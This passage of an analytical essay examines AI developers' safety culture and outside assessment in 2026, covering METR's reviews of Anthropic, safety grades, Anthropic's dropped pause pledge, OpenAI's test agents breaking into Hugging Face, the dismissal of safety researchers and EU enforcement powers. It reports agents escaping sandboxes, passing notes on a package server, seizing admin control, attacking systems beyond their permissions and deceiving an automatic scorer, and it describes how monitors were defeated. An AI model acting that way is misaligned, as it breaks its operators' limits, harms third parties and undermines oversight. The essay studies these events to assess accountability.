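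Anthropic appears to have partly adopted one recommendation about safeguards over five months. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) advised the company to expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10 per cent of use to nearly all, and to have people try to defeat the monitoring. Anthropic let a METR researcher work inside the company for several weeks to try this, and METR (2026) says the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic had fixed some of the weaknesses by August but still did not monitor all of its AI agents' work. METR and the blog may not be measuring coverage in the same way.

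### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's most serious criticism concerned how Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the work of AI researchers. If models could do this work, a company might improve them much faster than anyone could make them safe. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

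Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold. In their first answers, three had said this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR found no sign of strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It pointed out that following up only on the worrying answers could bias the result. One of the five never directly answered the question, so Anthropic's claim about "none of the participants" was inaccurate.

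The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who put the chance at 40 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1 per cent. A 40 per cent chance of a dangerous capability would be alarming, so even a unanimous result from sixteen employees could not have shown that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent, surveying more people and using more neutral wording.

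METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion. METR based its agreement partly on its own tests and partly on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a field of research.

This resembles the reasoning of the shuttle managers who took comfort from safe landings. It is somewhat better founded here, because thousands of users trying to get the most out of a model are likely to discover what it can do. They are less likely to notice a rare attempt at sabotage, particularly one the model conceals. Evidence from users also arrives only after the model's release, so it cannot help anyone decide whether to release the next one.

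METR had criticised the same survey in March. Anthropic had written both risk reports in February, so this does not show that it ignored the first criticism. The fair test is whether Anthropic relies on a similar survey in later reports.

METR published two versions of the May review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would make certain changes. The second version omits the complaint about "none of the participants" because METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement. METR (2026) tells readers to prefer the original version, which is sensible because a promised correction is even weaker evidence that a problem has been fixed than a declaration that it is closed.

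Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews but did not use it. Its only edit was to have METR rephrase a minor point that revealed too much about training. METR was also free to say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been conspicuous. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information. Until they do, the published reviews are the ones companies allowed, and a harsher review might never have appeared.

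Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted a broader examination in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes this pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside the four companies.

### What outside ratings measure

Most people who compare AI developers never read a technical review and are more likely to see a grade, such as those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators for nine companies, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of them answered. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, deciding for themselves how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

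| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Three of the six indicators for risk assessment involve outsiders: independent review of a company's safety evaluations, outside testing before release, and payments to people who report vulnerabilities. The other three concern the company's own tests. Because outside testing has no separate grade, a company that tests thoroughly in private could get the same C+ as one that invites many outsiders. None of the 37 indicators counts how many outside findings a company has corrected.

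The governance grade relates more closely to safety culture because three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing, including the company's record of handling employees who speak up. Murley and the NRC also looked for managers who discourage bad news. But a lack of public complaints could mean that employees are content or that they are afraid to speak. The institute said that Meta had a reasonable written whistleblowing policy but undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

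Two of the 37 indicators measure agreement with the institute more than safety. Companies get credit for answering its questionnaire and for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that it organised in October 2025. A company could object to that statement for reasons unrelated to carelessness. The two indicators probably do not affect the order of the companies, but they are a reason to give little weight to small differences between grades.

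*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored only companies' written safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. It compared twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the low scores only partly reflect how demanding the criteria are.

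One company scored 75 per cent for "strong risk culture" because its document contained most of the language the researchers were looking for. In Schein's terms, the score measures professed values, not underlying assumptions. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge as limitations that documented commitments may not reflect practice and that they scored the presence of commitments, not their quality. A company could raise its score by adding a paragraph on its open-door policy, whether or not employees felt safe using it.

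Some low scores are more informative than others. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. A company might have such people and not mention them, but it would have little reason to hide them. An outsider who finds no such role in the framework has good reason to ask the company about it.

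### How auditors could examine a culture

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed audits that go well beyond documents and tests of single models. They set out four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lowest level, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe this level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI developers.

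Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to soon reach the next level, where auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues accept that the top two levels are not yet feasible and call for research to make them so.

Their auditors would have access to governance records, staff interviews and figures on how the company allocates its computing power. With that access, an auditor in 2024 could have compared what OpenAI promised Leike's team with what it received, and asked team members what happened when they complained. The findings would have been far better evidence about culture than Leike's post or Brockman's reply.

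Brundage and colleagues class safety culture as slow to change and propose that auditors assess it in depth from time to time, with extra reviews prompted by major releases and serious incidents. Software would monitor whatever changes daily. This division seems sensible, but culture at an AI developer may change quickly. OpenAI created and dissolved Leike's team in less than a year. An auditor who visits every two or three years could miss much of a decline as fast as NASA's in the late 1990s.

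Auditors with access must also work out how to judge what they find, which the IAEA's review teams found difficult at nuclear plants. Auditors of AI developers would face the same difficulty in a younger industry, often while the company is paying them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, observe waiting periods before moving between auditing and industry, and use standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. They also want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. METR's agreements in 2026 offered Anthropic a chance to correct errors, but Anthropic's veto left METR without protection from company influence over its conclusions. Several of the proposal's contributors work for METR and other organisations that might carry out such audits, so they could benefit from the idea,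 but that is not a reason to reject it.

*Unsafe at any AUC*, published in July 2026, is more sceptical. It groups model-focused audits with "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", which people perform without considering how they lead to safer outcomes. This extends its warning against treating culture as something to install. The paper recommends senior roles for safety staff and a culture that accepts and rewards persistent critics, but these could become rituals too.

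One of its examples is Boeing, which told regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the 737 MAX. The MAX version differed in important ways, and fatal accidents followed. Anthropic made the same kind of argument when it cited Claude Opus 4.6's similarity to its predecessor as a reason to expect good behaviour. METR replied that the changes in scale and training might be too large for this argument to give strong assurance, but it classed the problem as minor, meaning very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion.

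Whether an outside review is just a ritual depends on what it can change. The gpt-oss review changed OpenAI's experiments, and METR's checklist led Anthropic to discover a mistake, so neither was just a ritual. But the gpt-oss review did not cover the decision to release the model, where commercial pressure would be strongest. Brundage and colleagues want to prevent auditing from becoming "a checkbox exercise" and propose a body to audit the auditors.

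### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. It replaced this policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old promise had been one of the firmest in the industry, so the change is a good test of whether outsiders can tell a weakened commitment from a corrected one.

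Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone while less careful developers carried on, the world could become less safe, because those developers would set the pace. It also said that its tests were too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone. The new policy replaced the pledge with commitments to regular risk reports and a published plan for improving safety.

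The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute were unpersuaded and described the industry-wide retreat from pause commitments as a "moving goalpost". The institute urged Anthropic to reverse its change. Even so, the experts gave Anthropic's framework a B-, the highest grade of the nine, and credited it with commitments to third-party audits.

METR's reviews support Anthropic's complaint about ambiguous tests. A company that has to ask 16 employees whether a model is dangerous does not have a dependable trigger for a pause. But the natural correction would have been a better trigger. Anthropic instead removed the obligation to stop, which does not make the tests clearer and goes further than the complaint justifies.

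The argument about competitors is stronger, and it may be right. If Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes other developers more careful, a pause by Anthropic alone could do harm. But outsiders cannot easily check that claim, and every developer can make it about itself. Stelling and colleagues had warned two months earlier that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall at all developers together. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, some of them citing competitors. Competition was also predictable. A promise to put safety first is mainly useful when competitors are close, because a company far ahead can pause without losing its lead.

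On balance, Anthropic weakened its commitment. In its favour, it did so openly and gave reasons that outsiders can assess. One change is also far from the habit of deferring commitments on Murley's list. It may even be more honest to withdraw a promise than to leave in place one that the company no longer intends to honour. But anyone who relied on the old pledge now has less protection, and the value of the replacement depends on how closely others scrutinise Anthropic's risk reports.

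That scrutiny remains partly optional. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose Anthropic's board, may request an outside review of the company's risk reports. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report. The trustees may have had good reasons, but probably not a shortage of qualified reviewers, since METR had already reviewed three of Anthropic's earlier risk assessments.

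## June to December 2026: AI agents' break-ins and the dispute over outside assessors

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is an AI model that works through a long task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI later published a dated account of what its staff had noticed, which gives outsiders a rare view of how the company handled a series of internal warnings. The break-in also led Anthropic and OpenAI to promise much closer outside review. By late November, critics were accusing OpenAI of backing out of its promise.

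### Who noticed the agents first

OpenAI often keeps its agents off the internet during training and testing. The agents still need to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal server that supplies software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents began leaving notes for one another on this server in May, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team saw examples of both the notes and the internet access around that time.

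On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff who investigated traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and saw that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the server, and staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, blocked the routes the agents had used, and told JFrog, the company that makes the server's software. OpenAI resumed cyber testing on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

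OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although other staff had noticed it in May and June. Similarly, one NRC inspector knew about the acid at Davis-Besse, but the information did not reach others at the agency.

| Event | Discovery | Notice to the company affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
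| Agents take over OpenAI's package server, from 26 June | OpenAI had an alert on 27 June and recognised the takeover on 5 July | OpenAI told JFrog on 6 July | By 5 August |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July |
| Agents break into more of OpenAI's own systems, up to 19 July | OpenAI on 19 July | OpenAI was itself the victim | By 5 August |

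At Hugging Face, AI agents ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) blamed an autonomous system of AI agents. The company reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

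OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached its data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.) On 20 July, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two because an attacker had stolen them. OpenAI then realised that the attack had come from its own test.

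Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI took a week to learn of the breach and that its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. Once OpenAI knew, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the day after.

One case is not the regular pattern on Murley's list, and the victim of a break-in is usually the first to notice it. But OpenAI's own account suggests that its checks should have caught the problem. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The on-call decision of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in.

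OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing that decision, since a company trying to hide bad news would have left it out. Otherwise, its report was less open than the one from Hugging Face, the victim. Forlini found OpenAI's report notably less technical, and it omitted the instructions OpenAI had given the agents.

### Break-ins by other companies' models

According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April. At least one breach therefore seems to have gone unacknowledged for about three months, whereas OpenAI acknowledged its role at Hugging Face eight days after that break-in ended.

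The publication date alone doesn't show that Anthropic was more secretive than OpenAI. Anthropic may have known about the breaches since April and kept quiet, or it may have found them only when OpenAI's announcement prompted a search of old records. Searching and then publishing would be a good sign. To tell which happened, an outsider also needs the date of discovery, preferably from someone who has seen the company's records.

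ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face case. ITPro also attributed incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations by a single outside testing firm, Irregular. If that is right, counting those incidents as three separate signs of weak safety culture would be the error that the NRC warns its officials against. The incidents do still raise a question about how each company supervised its contractor.

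### Paused training and a shelved model

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July and on 25 July halted all training and use of the experimental model behind most of the attack. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down everything that used that family of models, but on 29 July they found another version still running. The 23 July report may have been an honest mistake, but it is a small example of why claims that a model has been shut down need checking.

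The most promising correction changes what happens when staff are unsure. On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building software to stop a test automatically if nobody answers. Pausing by default is valuable because it doesn't rely on a tired engineer recognising an unfamiliar problem. Outsiders could check whether the procedure works by asking for a list of severe alerts and the time at which each activity stopped.

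In August OpenAI paused some training of Astra, its next major model, for two weeks and kept a larger training run on hold. Sam Altman said, "I think it is a good time to slow down" (quoted by thezvi). He had also moved computing power to monitoring and to research on controlling models, roughly what Leike's team had asked for in 2024. Earlier that summer, OpenAI had withdrawn another model from its own staff for further testing, although they liked using it (thezvi, *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*).

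In late September, OpenAI paused the training of new models again after more incidents with its agents, according to The Insider's *Исследователи нашли в системе мониторинга OpenAI уязвимость*. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got round controls on internet access on 20 September. OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably keep to its assigned tasks in internal tests.

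These decisions slowed OpenAI in a race with close competitors, so they are much better evidence of its priorities than a statement would be. They make it hard to argue that the company no longer cares about safety. But Murley's list also includes problems that recur after correction, and agents escaped OpenAI's controls in May, June, July and September. In July the agents took two days to get round the repairs. The most natural reading is that OpenAI responds seriously once it recognises a problem, but that its models are finding weaknesses faster than its staff can anticipate them. A company in that position needs outsiders to look for weaknesses its staff have missed.

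### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, to investigate how the agents had behaved at Hugging Face. OpenAI first invited the three researchers to its offices for two days, then invited them twice more, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning. This was so much material that the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that these agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

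METR and Redwood's 91-page report still contradicted OpenAI on the purpose of the attack. OpenAI described it as an attempt to steal the test answers. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce an answer to any task, and that they spent most of their effort convincing the automatic scorer that they had obtained the answers legitimately. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This matters for prevention, because locking up the answers would not have stopped agents that already had them. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

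OpenAI let this disagreement appear on the same day as its own report, and METR praised it for setting an excellent precedent. OpenAI did not ignore or suppress what the reviewers found, but it limited them from the start to events between 7 and 13 July. This scope was the review's main weakness, because it excluded the observations in May, the on-call decision of 27 June and the repairs of early July, which are the events that matter most for judging safety culture. METR and Redwood therefore produced good evidence about the agents' behaviour but very little about the company's.

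METR and Redwood ran a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test giving outsiders deep access to a developer's systems. Each sent one researcher. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them, and they worked on computers that never left the building.

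They tested the system OpenAI uses to watch its own agents for misbehaviour and found several weaknesses that could have let agents escape monitoring or exceed their permissions. They estimated that the system covered 75 to 94 per cent of the internal work done by agents running on OpenAI's more capable models, according to The Insider. They tested the version in place on or before 21 July, which OpenAI was already expanding while they worked.

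OpenAI received a 61-page report on these findings. The public got a short summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not disclose what it had removed, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI cut a password or a serious finding. These terms were less open than those of a year earlier, when METR could mention an edit in its review of gpt-oss. The reviewers had agreed to the terms, and according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, they said the pilot was not meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public. They expected future reviews to be more open.

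OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, so they are self-reported. The statement also covers only "production safeguards", which may not include every weakness in the 61 pages. The public evidence suggests that OpenAI acted on the review. Somebody who knew the original weaknesses could check how well by returning for a few days to try them again.

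### Two pledges and three dismissals

On 12 September Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company as embedded assessors, with the same access to internal systems and staff as employees. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, calling it "employee-like access". The promises came after two months of bad news about OpenAI's agents, and the promised access went well beyond anything METR had received from either company.

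About three weeks later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces posts in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had said or when. He received nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

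On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied any misconduct and denied leaking a story to The Information, a technology news site, about models whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. Wang said she had once opened a sensitive email by accident, because OpenAI had given her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She said she reported the mistake within minutes.

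They were most worried about the people still at OpenAI. They wrote that the dismissals had made these former colleagues afraid to speak, and afraid to work with outsiders in ways that had been normal a month before. They asked OpenAI to keep the September pledge, to preserve people's ability to monitor models' reasoning, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to give METR less access.

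OpenAI replied the next day in a statement printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising one. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them.

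Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. That may be true, but nothing published establishes it. People who lose their jobs often misjudge the reason, and a company can have good grounds for dismissing someone whose work it also finds inconvenient. Outsiders cannot test OpenAI's account, because it relies on a breach of trust that the company will not describe, though withholding the details may protect everyone's privacy.

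Documents could settle one disagreement between the two sides. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along. Dated copies of the policies would show which description is more accurate, as would Korbak's messages to METR. METR has its side of the correspondence, but its agreements with OpenAI may prevent it from publishing any.

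The NRC would also want to know whether the dismissals had made other employees reluctant to raise concerns. Even a justified dismissal can have that effect if nobody explains it. The letter is only modest evidence of fear, since former employees wrote it on behalf of their colleagues. Before the dismissals, 394 employees were willing to sign a petition in favour of pacing AI development. A few dozen confidential interviews by an outsider would show whether employees have since become less willing to speak up.

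### Four agreements in November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, the same week California sued the company over its safety record. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord but, as thezvi noticed, did not mention Altman's pledge.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to and may withhold information |
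| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on trial and error | One training run; the two sides have not settled the scope of a second assessment |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

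All four are credible organisations working on serious questions. Apollo will test four claims, including that OpenAI's models have never tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. METR can set its own priorities within the training run, and will see versions of the model from different stages of training and records from the monitoring system. A few years ago, no developer gave outsiders comparable access.

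Goodfire is the least like an outside reviewer because it will help OpenAI find and fix faults during training, a role thezvi compares to contract work. This may well make the models safer, but a helper that reports mainly to the company gives the public little independent evidence.

Altman had promised continuing access like an employee's, but the projects arranged so far have fixed lengths. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce has six weeks, and the two sides intend to add about eight more in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model. OpenAI calls these projects a first phase and says it expects to deepen the relationships. Under the current arrangements, assessors cannot see what happens after their projects end.

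The term "employee-like" is vaguer, because employees don't all see the same things. METR suggested a sensible meaning in October, when it wrote that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as "an employee studying similar questions". The agreements offer some of this access, including to source code, training data and unreleased models, but OpenAI decides what each task requires. It acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

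The assessors' access to people falls much further short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None can read the company's internal Slack messages, which are probably the best record of decisions like the one on 27 June. An assessor with only the monitoring logs can tell that an alert sounded, but not why people decided to let the test continue.

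Apollo has to work from a list of employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. That is reasonable for an assessor who needs a particular engineer to explain a dataset, but it doesn't help an employee who wants to report a problem without her manager finding out, particularly at a company that has just dismissed someone over his contact with METR.

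Apollo may not publish anything it learned from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs or if OpenAI confirmed it. If the logs were missing and OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, but not repeat what the engineer said. The rule keeps unverified claims out of a technical report, but it also gives OpenAI a veto over findings about culture, which assessors are most likely to learn from conversation.

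Apollo's redaction terms are better than the summer pilot's. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions, and it will publish two reports, each listing the questions it could not assess. When the two sides disagree, Apollo's main recourse is to say so publicly, which is roughly the protection METR lacked at OpenAI in August. On this point the agreements offer more than employee-like access, since an ordinary employee could not publish a critical report.

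Together, the agreements narrow the September pledge. Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to abandon quietly. Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public. Both have an obvious grievance, but the published terms support their criticism on duration, staff and internal messages. Nathan Calvin, another critic, thought METR's scope was extremely narrow but the agreements were a reasonable first step, which seems right. OpenAI has also just let in four sets of reviewers that no law required it to admit, so it has not ignored outside review.

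### Confidentiality and independence

OpenAI's main defence is that nobody has yet agreed on standards for embedded assessment, and that it must balance access against security and confidentiality. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Developers have some reason to worry about secrets. AI companies fear that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, according to The Straits Times, and METR works for several competing developers at once. In August, METR also reported in *Updates*, its list of publications, that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and had later probed its systems. It believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A developer could fairly ask for evidence of better security before sharing details of an unreleased model.

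The summer pilot showed how to handle much of this problem. Researchers who work under escort on the company's own computers cannot easily copy its code, although they can still remember an idea. Brundage and colleagues had recommended much the same arrangement in January. Confidentiality therefore justifies OpenAI's control over where assessors work and its removal of technical details from their reports. It is a weaker reason for deciding which employees they may meet. It does not justify ending an assessment after six weeks, because someone who might leak a secret can do so in the first week.

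Mother Jones argues that an investigation is not truly independent if the company has the final say over much of its content. It also objects that OpenAI can, in many cases, approve the individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Hardly any review of an AI developer has met that standard of independence. METR's reviews of Anthropic did not, because Anthropic could have vetoed them. The standard suits an auditor whose signature people will rely on, but it is too strict for judging whether anyone learned anything from a review. METR and Redwood worked under heavy restrictions in August and still corrected OpenAI's account of why its agents attacked.

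The more serious gap is that, as thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They cover models, tests and monitoring. An assessor could find all three in good order without learning whether staff now stop a test when an alert sounds, or whether anyone is afraid to say so when they don't. The first phase should have covered those questions, because the summer's failures were partly due to people not passing on what they knew.

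### What Anthropic has done about its pledge

Anthropic made its promise first and has attracted less criticism for how it has kept that promise. METR's list of publications shows some of the outside work Anthropic has allowed since. METR published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day the model came out. It then reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on misbehaviour by models in high-stakes settings and on automated research, and published the reviews on 20 October and 5 November. The report therefore received outside scrutiny, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested any when the report came out.

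These reviews are useful, but they continue an arrangement from before September, in which METR examines a case that Anthropic has written, and they don't require anyone to work inside the company. The closest thing to an embedded assessment on METR's list is its test of Anthropic's monitoring, which METR published in March, six months before the pledge. As of 5 November, METR had listed nothing similar at Anthropic since then.

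METR is only one possible assessor, and it usually announces a project after finishing it, so Anthropic may already have assessors at work. Two months is also a short time to negotiate access to a company's most valuable secrets, though OpenAI signed its agreements in about that time. OpenAI's agreements were published, which gave critics specific terms to object to, and Anthropic should not be rated higher because it has disclosed less. Its pledge should be considered unverified until it or its assessors publish comparable terms.

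## Who can order an AI developer to act, as of December 2026

Critics of OpenAI's November agreements could object to the terms but had no power to change them. As of December 2026, it is mostly true that AI developers in the United States have no regulator with intervention criteria, which are conditions set in advance under which a regulator must consider or take stronger action. This is only partly true in Europe, where the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from sale.

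| Power, and when it took effect | What triggers it | Who decides | Strongest result | Does an unanswered review finding count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | A suspected breach, or serious concern about a large-scale risk | European Commission | Withdrawal from the EU market; fines | As evidence |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Failure to publish, report or follow the company's own framework | A court, if the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million per violation | Only if the framework promises an answer |
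| California's consumer and nuisance laws, long in force | Unlawful, unfair or misleading business practices; danger to the public | A court | An order to change practices; penalties | As evidence |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, long in force | Unfair or deceptive practices | The commission or a court | An order to change practices | As evidence, unless an earlier order covers it |
| White House Accord, signed September 2026 | The company's own promise | The company | None | No |
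| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Failure to publish or report, or false statements | A court, if the attorney general sues | Up to $3 million for a repeated violation | Only if the framework promises an answer |

### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not demand information, get access to models or order recalls until August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

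The Commission's AI Office can ask a developer for documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. A scientific panel can alert the office to a risk. The office may then negotiate with the developer, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses access or disobeys an order risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

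These steps resemble Murley's graduated response, but the law leaves the decision to move from one step to the next almost entirely to the Commission. The Commission is not obliged to act, however many incidents or overdue corrections there are, and no rule requires developers to answer outside reviewers. The Commission could still use an unanswered finding as evidence that the developer had failed to reduce a risk it knew about.

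The law also mainly covers models that companies put on the market, and largely exempts research and testing before then. The Commission could keep an experimental model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack from European customers, but would have a much harder time stopping OpenAI from training it or using it internally in California.

### The Code of Practice's list of healthy signs

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* summarises the commitments and notes that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, but it must still comply with the Act.

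One of the Code's commitments is to promote "a healthy risk culture". Measure 8.3 asks companies to make sure that the people responsible for systemic risks take a reasoned and balanced approach to them, and gives examples of what a healthy culture looks like:

- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
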